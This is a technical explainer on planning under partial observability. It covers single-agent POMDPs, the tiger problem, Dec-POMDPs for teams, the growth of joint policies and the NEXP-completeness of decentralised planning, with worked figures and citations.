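# Dec-POMDPs and I-POMDPs: planning for several agents under partial observability, and the cost of adding agents

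## Planning by a single agent that cannot see everything

Decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs) and interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (I-POMDPs) are mathematical frameworks for planning when several agents act in the same world and none of them sees all of it. A Dec-POMDP is for a team whose members share one reward. A planner works out every member's part in advance, but each member then has to act on its own observations alone. An I-POMDP is for one agent that has its own interests and keeps beliefs about the world and the other agents.

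Both frameworks extend an older single-agent model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers have studied since the 1960s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) motivates the model with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has to choose actions even though it sometimes tries to move and stays where it is, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner.

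### The model and the belief

A POMDP has these parts:

- a set S of states, one of which is the true state of the world at each step;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set O of observations, with probabilities P(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
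- a horizon h, the number of decision steps to plan for.

The agent also starts with some probability distribution over the states. If it could see the state directly, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the best action in an MDP depends only on the present state and the number of steps left. An agent in a POMDP has no such luxury. It has only its history, the observations it has received and the actions it has taken, and a policy is a rule from histories to actions. (For a policy without randomness the observations are enough, since the rule itself fixes which actions came in between.)

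Histories get long. What rescues the single agent is that it can throw the history away and keep a belief, a probability distribution b over the states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the rest, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1.

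Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square, tries to move east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from two identical observations because it knew which way it was trying to move.

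The belief is enough for planning because the future depends on the past only through the present state. A history can matter to the agent only by changing how likely each present state is, and the belief records those probabilities. Updating the belief requires only the previous belief, the last action and the last observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects, and the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The single most probable state is not enough, since an agent that is badly lost may do better to stop and look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

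With beliefs in place of states, planning becomes a recursion. Write V_t(b) for the best expected total reward with t steps left and belief b, and set V_0 to zero. Then

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[\sum_{s \in S} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

where b^{a,o} is the updated belief. Papers on endless problems multiply the second term by a discount factor below 1, which a finite horizon does not need. There is no separate term for gathering information. An action that only informs the agent pays off, if it does, through better decisions in the second term.

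### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can instead listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game resets and the tiger goes behind a random door. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005), which introduced I-POMDPs, starts from this single-agent game. The problem also has two-agent versions, one for a team and one for self-interested agents.

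Let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose one step remains. Opening the right-hand door is worth

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$$

and listening is worth −1 whatever the belief. Opening is at least as good when 110p − 100 ≥ −1, that is, when p ≥ 99/110 = 0.9. By symmetry the agent should open the left-hand door when p is 0.1 or less. In between it listens, though not to learn anything, since there is no later decision for the growl to inform. Listening is just the cheapest thing on offer: at p = 0.5, opening a door is worth −45.

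Now let the agent listen from p = 0.5. One growl from the left gives

$$p = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

which falls short of 0.9, and opening the right-hand door would be worth −6.5. A second growl from the left gives

$$p = \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

and opening is now worth about 6.7. Had the second growl come from the right, it would have cancelled the first exactly and put the agent back at 0.5.

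Because opposite growls cancel, many different histories lead to the same belief. Ten rounds of listening can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of growls, but the belief depends only on the difference between the left and right counts, which can take just 11 values.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two steps left, the optimal policy is to listen first, however certain the agent is about which door to open. Opening a door resets the game, so an agent that opened one first would be at p = 0.5 for its last step, where the best action is to listen. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, and starting from p = 0.5, the optimal policy is to keep listening until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required lead is five.

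### Policy trees

A plan for a fixed number of steps can be drawn as a tree, in which each node is an action and each branch below it is a possible observation. For three steps of the tiger problem starting from p = 0.5, the top node is "listen". It has one branch for a growl on the left and one for a growl on the right, and both lead to another "listen". Each of those nodes branches again, giving four nodes at the bottom. There, the agent opens the right-hand door after two growls on the left, opens the left-hand door after two growls on the right, and listens again after one growl on each side.

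The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. In general a tree for h steps has

$$1 + |O| + |O|^2 + \dots + |O|^{h-1} = \frac{|O|^h - 1}{|O| - 1}$$

nodes, one for every observation history the agent might have when it acts. Ten steps of the tiger problem need 1,023 nodes, and ten steps with five possible observations need about 2.4 million.

Listening twice contributes −2 to the value of the seven-node tree. The two growls agree and are right with probability 0.7225, agree and are wrong with probability 0.0225, and disagree with probability 0.255. The tree's expected total is −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72, compared with −3 for listening three times.

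Every fixed tree has an expected reward from each state, so its value at a belief is the average of those rewards weighted by the belief. Plotted against p, this value is a straight line. The optimal value V_t is the upper edge of all these lines. Exact algorithms rely on permanently dropping any tree whose line never reaches that edge. The tiger problem has three one-step trees, one for each action, and each is best at some beliefs. They combine into 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees, of which Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five. Building three-step trees from those five gives 3 × 5² = 75 candidates, compared with 3⁷ = 2,187 if no trees are ever dropped.

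### How hard the problem is

Dropping useless trees helps a great deal on small problems, but it does not remove the worst case. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. They work with yes-or-no questions, so the question about a POMDP becomes whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward. Five classes matter for planning:

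- **P** holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length.
- **NP** holds the problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** holds the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** holds the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.
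- **NEXP** holds the problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time, and the solution may itself be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones before it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) notes that theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

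A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed how the difficulty of planning depends on what the agent sees. Planning is P-complete if the agent sees the full state. It is NP-complete if the agent observes nothing, and a plan is then a list of actions short enough to guess and check. With partial observations, planning is PSPACE-complete. It is harder than with no observations because the plan has to branch on what the agent observes.

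Bernstein and colleagues state the PSPACE result for horizons below the number of states. Some limit is needed because a horizon of a million takes only seven digits to write, so a short problem description could otherwise require an enormously long plan. With this limit, a computer can work through the value recursion one branch at a time, storing only the beliefs along the current branch. This takes little memory but exponential time in the worst case.

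### The two curses

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, separate two sources of the difficulty. One is the curse of dimensionality, which comes from having too many states. With n states, a belief is a point in a continuous space with n − 1 dimensions, and a grid covering that space soon becomes too large to use as n grows. If probabilities go up in steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points for two states and about 20 million for twenty.

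The curse of history comes from having too many sequences of actions and observations. After t steps there are (|A||O|)^t of them, which is about 60 million after ten steps of the tiger problem. A problem can have either curse without the other. The tiger problem has only two states, while a problem with thousands of states may have few histories that matter.

Both curses mainly affect planning rather than keeping track of the world. Pineau and colleagues note that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Their method computes values only at a chosen set of beliefs and handled problems with around a thousand states. Later planners use sampling. POMCP, which *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes as widely adopted, represents the belief as a collection of sampled states and grows a search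 tree only along simulated histories. This approach eases both curses, but large observation spaces remain relatively difficult for the best current planners, according to *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026).

Some special cases also have guarantees. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, assume that, whatever the state is, the agent can guess it correctly from the latest observation alone with at least some fixed probability. Over a long enough run of recent steps, at least one guess was then almost certainly right, so the planner needs only that stretch of history and a distribution over when the last right guess occurred. The running time is still more than polynomial, but its exponent grows only with the logarithm of the horizon divided by the permitted error. It is now less clear whether anyone can do much better,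 because the known lower bound rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve logical satisfiability problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it.

### A second agent as noise

A POMDP can roughly account for another agent by treating that agent's actions as part of the randomness of the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tried this on the tiger problem. At each step, each door opens by itself with probability 0.1, and neither opens with probability 0.8. If a door that opens this way also resets the tiger, the belief drifts back towards 0.5 between growls, from 0.85 to 0.78, and a second matching growl raises it only to about 0.95 instead of 0.97. Opening the door opposite the growls is then worth about 4.8 instead of 6.7.

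That loss is modest, but the noise's fixed probabilities cause a more serious problem. The planning agent's beliefs do not include the other agent, so it cannot learn what the other agent tends to do, however long the two interact.

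## What a Dec-POMDP models

A Dec-POMDP gives each agent its own actions and observations instead of treating the other agents as noise, and the planner decides what all of them will do. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of robots clearing trash from an office. One robot can carry a small trash can, but a large can takes two robots. Each robot knows its own battery level and sees the cans near it, but doesn't know the other robots' battery levels or what they have seen. The robots share the aim of removing as much trash as possible in the time available.

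### The definition

A Dec-POMDP for N agents has these parts:

- a set S of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state;
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i, so that a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) contains one action per agent;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a);
- a set Oᵢ of observations for each agent i, so that a joint observation o = (o₁, …, o_N) contains one observation per agent;
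- observation probabilities P(o | s′, a);
- a single reward R(s, a) for the whole team;
- a horizon h.

At each step all the agents act at once, the state changes, and agent i receives only its own observation oᵢ. It doesn't see the other agents' actions or observations, or the reward, which the planner uses to compare plans. If the modeller wants the agents to see their rewards, the observations have to include them.

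A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's observation histories to its actions, so it is a policy tree like the ones in the single-agent case. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, π_N) has one such tree per agent. Write ō = (ō₁, …, ō_N) for the histories of all the agents, and π(ō) for the joint action that results when each agent looks up its own history in its own tree. The value of the joint policy from state s and histories ō is then

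$$V^{\pi}(s,\bar o) = R(s,\pi(\bar o)) + \sum_{s'}\sum_{o} P(s' \mid s,\pi(\bar o))\,P(o \mid s',\pi(\bar o))\,V^{\pi}(s',\bar o\,o)$$

where ō o means the histories with the new observations added. At the last step only the reward remains. Averaging the value at empty histories over b₀ gives the value of the whole joint policy, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy for which this is as high as possible. The planner can ignore randomised policies, since at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic.

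This recursion evaluates a fixed joint policy, so unlike the POMDP recursion, it has no maximum over actions. Adding one would choose the best joint action separately for every combination of histories. After hearing two growls on the left, agent 1 might then have to open a door if agent 2 had heard the same, and listen if agent 2 had not. Agent 1 can't follow that instruction because it doesn't know what agent 2 heard. Its action can depend only on its own history, and this one restriction separates a Dec-POMDP from a large POMDP.

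Each agent must act on its own observations alone, but this restriction does not apply to planning. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the model does not specify who computes the joint policy. Many algorithms assume a single planner that has the whole model, computes every policy tree in advance and distributes them to the agents. The agents then know one another's policies while they act, but not one another's observations or actions.

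### Where the model came from

The idea of a team whose members share a goal but have different information is older than the POMDP. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such teams in the 1950s and 1960s, in work that became known as team theory. In the theory's basic form, each member sees something about the state and picks an action once, and all members receive the same payoff.

When agents make a sequence of decisions, what each agent has seen so far matters, and earlier work on decentralised control often relied on the agents sharing this information. Bernstein and colleagues describe an algorithm from 1982 in which the agents share what they know at every step, with a delay of up to one step, and another from 1996 in which they share it every K steps. The set of states used by the second algorithm grows doubly exponentially with K, so it is of little use for agents that rarely or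 never communicate.

Bernstein and colleagues dropped the sharing and defined the Dec-POMDP in 2000. In 2002 they gave a slightly more general version, in which observations and rewards can depend on the state before the action as well as the state after it. In *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) note that the older version can represent the newer one if each state records a pair of states.

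Also in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* derived nearly the same model by adding time steps and noisy observations to the one-shot problem of team theory. Seuken and Zilberstein proved the two models equivalent for agents that remember everything they observe. Pynadath and Tambe's model also includes a rule by which each agent condenses its history into an internal summary. In 2005 Seuken and Zilberstein knew of no proposed rule that did more than store the full history, and in 2016 Oliehoek and Amato still knew of no general summary that could replace the history during execution without loss.

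### The tiger problem for a team

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced a two-agent tiger problem that has been a standard test since. Both agents face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one, and each can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the growl from the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either opens a door, the tiger goes behind a random door and both agents hear a growl from a random side, so an agent that was listening can't tell that its partner opened a door, even if the tiger has just attacked them both.

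| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the prize door | +20 |
| One opens the prize door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Most of these rewards are the sum of the single-agent rewards. The two exceptions are opening the tiger's door together, which gives −50 instead of −200, and opening different doors, which gives −100 instead of −90. The agents therefore lose less when both open the tiger's door than when only one does.

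With two steps, the best joint policy is to listen twice, for a total of −4. This is a little frustrating, because after one round of listening the agents often have enough information between them to act. Their growls agree with probability 0.745. When they agree they are right 97% of the time, and opening the opposite door together would be worth 17.9. But neither agent can tell whether the growls agree. If each simply trusts its own growl, they open different doors 25.5% of the time, and the expected reward for that step is

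$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 \approx -12.2$$

compared with −2 for listening again.

With three steps, the agents can be more careful. Each follows the seven-node tree from the single-agent problem, opening a door only after hearing two matching growls. Oliehoek and Amato report that this joint policy is optimal for three steps. The third step can go as follows.

| What the agents heard in the first two steps | Probability | Reward at the third step |
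|---|---|---|
| Both heard two correct growls | 0.522 | +20 |
| One heard two correct growls, the other one of each | 0.368 | +9 |
| Both heard one of each | 0.065 | −2 |
| One heard two correct growls, the other two wrong ones | 0.033 | −100 |
| One heard two wrong growls, the other one of each | 0.011 | −101 |
| Both heard two wrong growls | 0.0005 | −50 |

Weighting the rewards by their probabilities gives 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening leaves 5.19.

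The agents have different evidence in about 41% of cases. Usually one opens the prize door while the other is still listening, and the team gets 9 instead of 20. The worst common case is the fourth row, where each agent is 97% sure where the tiger is and they open different doors. Anyone who heard all four growls would know that they cancel out, leaving the tiger equally likely to be on either side.

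### Why a belief about the state is not enough

Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) warn in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* that team members can't just run single-agent methods side by side. So it isn't enough for each agent to keep a belief about where the tiger is and act on that, as a single agent does.

An agent can't update its belief about the state without some idea of what the other agents are doing, because Bayes' rule requires the joint action and the agent knows only its own part of it. Suppose agent 1 listens at the first step and hears a growl on the left. If agent 2 was also listening, agent 1 should now assign probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. But if agent 2 opened a door, the growl was random and agent 1 should stay at 0.5.

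Suppose agent 1 knows that both agents listened twice, has heard two growls on the left, and believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. It still can't choose an action for the third step, because the best action for that belief depends on agent 2's policy. If agent 2 follows the seven-node tree, opening the right-hand door is worth 11.1 to the team and listening is worth 3.7. But if agent 2 will open the left-hand door at the third step whatever it hears, opening the right-hand door is worth −100 and listening about −98. Agent 1's best option is then to open the left-hand door too, which is worth about −48. It is almost sure the tiger is there, but the team's penalty is smaller when both agents open the tiger's door than when only one does.

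Agent 2's next action depends on what it has heard as well as on its policy, so even if agent 1 knows the policy, it has to estimate what agent 2 has heard. If agent 1 has heard two growls on the left, it should assign probability 0.70 to agent 2 having also heard two on the left, 0.255 to one on each side, and 0.04 to two on the right. The figure of 11.1 above is an average over these possibilities.

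These probabilities don't generally follow from the belief about the tiger, so agent 1 may need to store more than that belief. For example, the problem could have a fourth step. If agent 1 heard two growls on the left and then opened the right-hand door, the tiger has moved at random and agent 1's belief is 0.5. If it heard two growls on the right and opened the left-hand door, its belief is also 0.5. But the probability that agent 2 first heard two growls on the left is 0.70 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If agent 2's next action depends on those growls, agent 1 should expect different behaviour from it in the two cases.

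What agent 1 needs is a belief over pairs, each made up of a state and a history of agent 2. Nair and colleagues show how to update it. When agent 1 takes action a₁ and observes o₁, the new probability of state s′ together with agent 2's history ō₂ followed by o₂ is

$$b_1'(s', \bar o_2 o_2) \;\propto\; \sum_{s} b_1(s,\bar o_2)\,P(s' \mid s, a_1, \pi_2(\bar o_2))\,P(o_1, o_2 \mid s', a_1, \pi_2(\bar o_2))$$

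where the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. This is the single-agent update with agent 2's history added to the state and agent 2's action filled in from its policy. With the policies of all the others fixed in this way, an agent faces an ordinary POMDP, and solving it gives the agent's best response, a policy that is optimal against those particular policies. The POMDP is a large one, though. After t steps the others could have any of |O|^((N−1)t) combinations of histories, and each combination can go with any state.

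This belief can also cover the remaining parts of the other agents' policy trees instead of their histories. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use this form to build policies backwards from the last step. The planner has not yet decided how the agents will act in earlier steps, so it can't assign probabilities to their histories. It can still work out which tree is best for one agent, given some distribution over the states and the trees the others might follow from that point.

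To compute a belief, agent 1 needs agent 2's policy, π₂, or a guess about it. But a good choice of π₂ depends on agent 2's beliefs, which depend on agent 1's policy. The problem description includes neither policy, because the planner has to find them. Oliehoek and Amato therefore treat such beliefs as planning tools for working out what would happen if the other agents behaved in a particular way. An agent carrying out a finished plan doesn't need a belief, because it just looks up its history in its policy tree.

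### Neighbouring models

A decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. For example, the state might be the positions of several robots, each of which sees its own position perfectly. The team tiger problem is not a Dec-MDP, because the growls can still be misleading even when all of them are combined. In the robot example, no robot knows where the others are, so each still has to act on a partial view. In the worst case, Dec-MDPs are as hard to solve as Dec-POMDPs in general. If every agent sees the whole state for itself, however, no agent has to infer what the others know, and the team can plan as a single MDP agent that chooses joint actions.

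If each agent has its own reward Rᵢ(s, a), the model is a partially observable stochastic game. The states, transitions and observations work as before, but in general no joint policy is optimal, because a change that helps one agent may hurt another. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Oliehoek and Amato note that there may be several equilibria with no clear way to pick the best, and that the agents may have to randomise.

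Communication can change the problem more than either of these. Suppose the agents can tell each other everything they observe at every step, instantly, without errors and without reducing their reward. Everyone then knows the joint observation and the joint action, so the team can use Bayes' rule to maintain one shared belief about the state. The problem becomes a POMDP with a single agent that chooses joint actions. In the two-step tiger problem, the agents can listen once, compare growls and open a door together if they agree, which raises the value from −4 to 10.8. With three steps, they can pool four growls before opening a door, which raises the value from 5.19 to 13.0.

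The resulting POMDP can still be very large because its description grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006) point out in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*. Ten agents with three actions each, for example, have 59,049 joint actions. Free and unlimited communication is also rare in practice. When messages are costly or limited, the modeller can treat sending a message as an action and receiving one as an observation, which makes the problem an ordinary Dec-POMDP again.

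Spaan and colleagues give an example in which two agents have to meet at one of two places, called heaven and hell, without knowing which is which. A priest can tell them, but each visit has a cost. If messages have a high cost, both agents should visit the priest. If a message costs less than a visit, one agent can go and then tell the other. The modeller doesn't have to decide in advance what a message means, because the planner can choose the sender's and receiver's policies together, including when to send a message and how to respond to it.

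## How the number of joint policies grows

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the best joint policy, so it is natural to ask how many there are. The answer follows from the size of a policy tree. A tree for h steps has (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1) nodes, and the agent can take any of its |A| actions at each one. One agent therefore has

$$|A|^{\frac{|O|^h-1}{|O|-1}}$$

policies. Any policy of one agent can go with any policy of another, so N agents with the same numbers of actions and observations have

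$$|A|^{\,N\,\frac{|O|^h-1}{|O|-1}}$$

joint policies. In the team tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, the numbers are as follows.

| Horizon | Nodes in one tree | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each added agent multiplies it by the number of policies one agent has. At horizon 3, each agent has 2,187 policies, so adding a third agent raises the total from 4.8 million to about 10 billion.

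Adding a step to the horizon increases the number of joint policies much more. A policy tree with one more step consists of a first action and a complete shorter tree for each observation that might follow. If there were J joint policies before the step was added, there are now |A|^N × J^|O|, or 9J² for two agents in the tiger problem. The number of digits roughly doubles with every step, and by horizon 6 there are about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ joint policies. This growth is doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

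How fast the number of joint policies grows with the horizon depends mainly on the number of observations. In a standard box-pushing problem, two robots have four actions and five observations each. They have about 2.1 × 10³⁷ joint policies at horizon 3 and about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ at horizon 4.

These figures would be larger if a policy had to specify an action for every history of actions and observations. In the three-step tiger problem, each agent has 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 such histories, which would give it about 3.3 × 10²⁰ policies instead of 2,187. Most of them would differ only in what the agent does after actions it never takes, so there is no need to count them separately.

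### Three exponentials

Papers often describe Dec-POMDPs as "exponential in the number of agents", which can refer to any of three quantities that grow at very different rates. A method that reduces one of them may not reduce the others.

Adding agents enlarges the tables that define the problem, even before any planning starts. The transition table has |S|²|A|^N entries, one for each combination of a state, a joint action and a next state. For the tiger problem, Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, calculate this as 2 × 2 × 3^N, which is 36 entries for two agents and 236,196 for ten. The observation table is larger, with |S||A|^N|O|^N entries, or about 121 million for ten agents. Karabulut and Braun get only 2,048 for ten agents because they simplify the model by omitting actions from the observation probabilities. In the tiger problem, these probabilities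 must depend on the actions, because a growl is informative only if every agent listened.

Evaluating a joint policy is also exponential in N. The recursion for the value of a fixed joint policy computes one number for each pair of a state and a combination of the agents' histories. After t observations each, the agents can have |O|^(Nt) combinations of histories, so the total number of values is

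$$|S|\left(1 + |O|^{N} + |O|^{2N} + \dots + |O|^{(h-1)N}\right)$$

For two agents and three steps of the tiger problem, this is 2 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 42. For ten agents it is about 2.1 million. (Karabulut and Braun give the evaluation cost as on the order of |S||O|^(Nh), which is a looser bound.)

The third quantity is the number of joint policies. The simplest way to solve a Dec-POMDP is to evaluate every joint policy and keep the best. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the total computation for this brute-force method as the number of joint policies multiplied by the computation needed to evaluate one. The table shows all three quantities for the tiger problem at horizon 3, extended to more agents. The last column assumes a computer that computes a billion values per second. This is optimistic for ten agents, because a single value can then involve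 a sum over 1,024 joint observations.

| Agents | Transition entries | Values to evaluate one joint policy | Joint policies | Brute-force time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 42 | 4,782,969 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 108 | 146 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 972 | 2,114 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3,350 years |
| 10 | 236,196 | 2,099,202 | 2.5 × 10³³ | 1.7 × 10²³ years |

At this horizon, adding one agent multiplies the size of the transition table by 3, the computation needed to evaluate a joint policy by about 4, and the number of joint policies by 2,187. With four steps, the factors are 3, about 8 and about 14 million. So for all but the shortest horizons, the number of joint policies grows by far the fastest of the three.

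The tables and the computation needed for evaluation are also easier to reduce. A table with a regular pattern doesn't have to be written out in full. Karabulut and Braun reproduce the tiger problem's file from a standard software toolbox, in which two lines specify all 36 transition probabilities. One line sets every entry to 0.5, and the other makes an exception for when both agents listen, which leaves the tiger where it is. The same two rules would work for ten agents.

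A planner can estimate the value of a joint policy by simulating it many times and averaging the rewards. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that learning algorithms estimate values by sampling in this way instead of summing over all states and observations. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of runs and how much their rewards vary, not directly on the number of possible histories.

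Reducing the number of joint policies usually excludes some of the better ones. For example, a planner could consider only policies in which each agent reacts to its latest observation and ignores earlier ones. After the first step, each agent in the tiger problem would then have just 3² = 9 possible rules, however long the horizon. But an agent that remembers only one growl can't wait for two matching growls before opening a door, so the team could no longer use its best three-step policy. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the whole history. If the agents are interchangeable, a planner can avoid this loss by counting how many of them follow each policy, but in most teams they aren't.

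### What the count leaves out

Amato counts policies to give an intuition for why Dec-POMDPs are so hard. An agent that can see where the tiger is needs only a rule that maps two states to three actions, and there are 3² = 9 such rules. An agent that hears growls instead has 2,187 policies for three steps, and a team of two such agents has 4.8 million. The complexity class also rises, from P for the agent that sees the state, to PSPACE for the single agent with partial observations, to NEXP for the team. Amato adds that these counts apply to the simplest possible method and that the best methods are more sophisticated.

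The intuition is reasonable as far as it goes, but it fails for a central controller. Suppose the two agents send every growl to a controller, which then chooses both of their actions. The controller has four possible joint observations and nine joint actions. Its policy tree for three steps has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes, so it has

$$9^{21} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{20}$$

policies, about 23 trillion times as many as the team. Every joint policy of the team is among them, since the controller could always choose to base each agent's action on that agent's growls alone. If the number of policies determined the difficulty, the controller would have much the harder problem. Yet Amato and colleagues list the controller's problem as PSPACE-complete and the team's as NEXP-complete, and theorists believe that PSPACE is the smaller class.

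The controller has an advantage because it can keep a belief about the tiger and solve its problem piece by piece. Opposite growls cancel and opening a door resets the game, so only one belief is possible at the first step, three at the second and five at the third. For each of these nine combinations of step and belief, the controller compares nine joint actions, working backwards from the last step. It therefore finds the best of its 10²⁰ policies by computing only 81 values.

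This works because the controller's decisions are separate. What it does after four growls on the left has no effect on what it should do after three on the left and one on the right. The team's decisions are tied together. After two rounds of listening, each agent has four possible histories, which makes 16 combinations, and agent 1 must take the same action in all four combinations where it heard two growls on the left. How good that action is depends on what agent 2 does in each of the four, and agent 2's actions are tied together in the same way. These ties give the team fewer policies than the controller, but they also prevent the planner from solving the problem one belief at a time.

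They also mean that the planner can't rely on improving one agent's policy at a time. Take the second step of a two-step game, after both agents have listened once. Suppose the current plan is for both agents to open the right-hand door whatever they hear. If agent 1 hears a growl on the right, the tiger is probably behind that door, but opening it is still agent 1's best action. It is worth −39.5 to the team, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the other door. After a growl on the left, opening the right-hand door is better still. The same holds for agent 2, so neither agent can improve the plan by changing only its own actions at this step. But if both agents switched to listening, they would get −2 for the step instead of −15.

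A problem with many joint policies can also be easy to solve. If ten agents each have their own pair of doors and their own tiger, and the team reward is the sum of their individual rewards, they still have 2.5 × 10³³ joint policies at horizon 3, with the same three actions and two observations as before. But no agent's actions affect the others, so the planner only has to solve the single-agent tiger problem once and give every agent a copy of the solution.

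*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes a method that works with the histories of individual agents instead of handling joint policies one by one, even when the agents' decisions are tied together. Here a history contains the agent's own actions, including the latest. In the tiger problem, one agent has 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 of these histories over three steps and 777 over four, while its number of policies grows from 2,187 to 14 million. Many policies share each history. For example, "listen, hear left, listen, hear left, open the right-hand door" fixes the actions at three of the seven nodes in a three-step policy tree, so it occurs in 3⁴ = 81 different trees. Anything the planner works out about that history is useful for all 81, and for every joint policy that contains one of them.

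The method then uses an integer programming solver to fit the agents' histories together. Integer programmes are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The memory this takes grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents, whereas the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. This is a real improvement, but according to the paper, the growth is still quickly overwhelming, as it was for every other exact method at the time.

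## Why two agents already make the worst case intractable

Planning for a team of separate agents is harder in the worst case than planning for a central controller, even though the controller has far more policies to choose from. Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least a given number K. They proved that for two agents, or any larger fixed number, this problem is NEXP-complete when the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The same holds for Dec-MDPs, where the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. An algorithm that finds the best joint policy and its value also solves this decision problem, so planning is at least as hard.

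With longer horizons both problems are still NEXP-hard, but they may no longer belong to NEXP.

### Guessing and checking a joint policy

The problem belongs to NEXP because a computer can guess a joint policy and check it in exponential time. With a horizon below |S|, each agent has fewer than |O|^|S| observation histories, so the computer can write down each agent's policy tree in exponential time. It can then compute the joint policy's value recursively, using fewer than |S| × |O|^(N|S|) values, and compare the result with K, also in exponential time.

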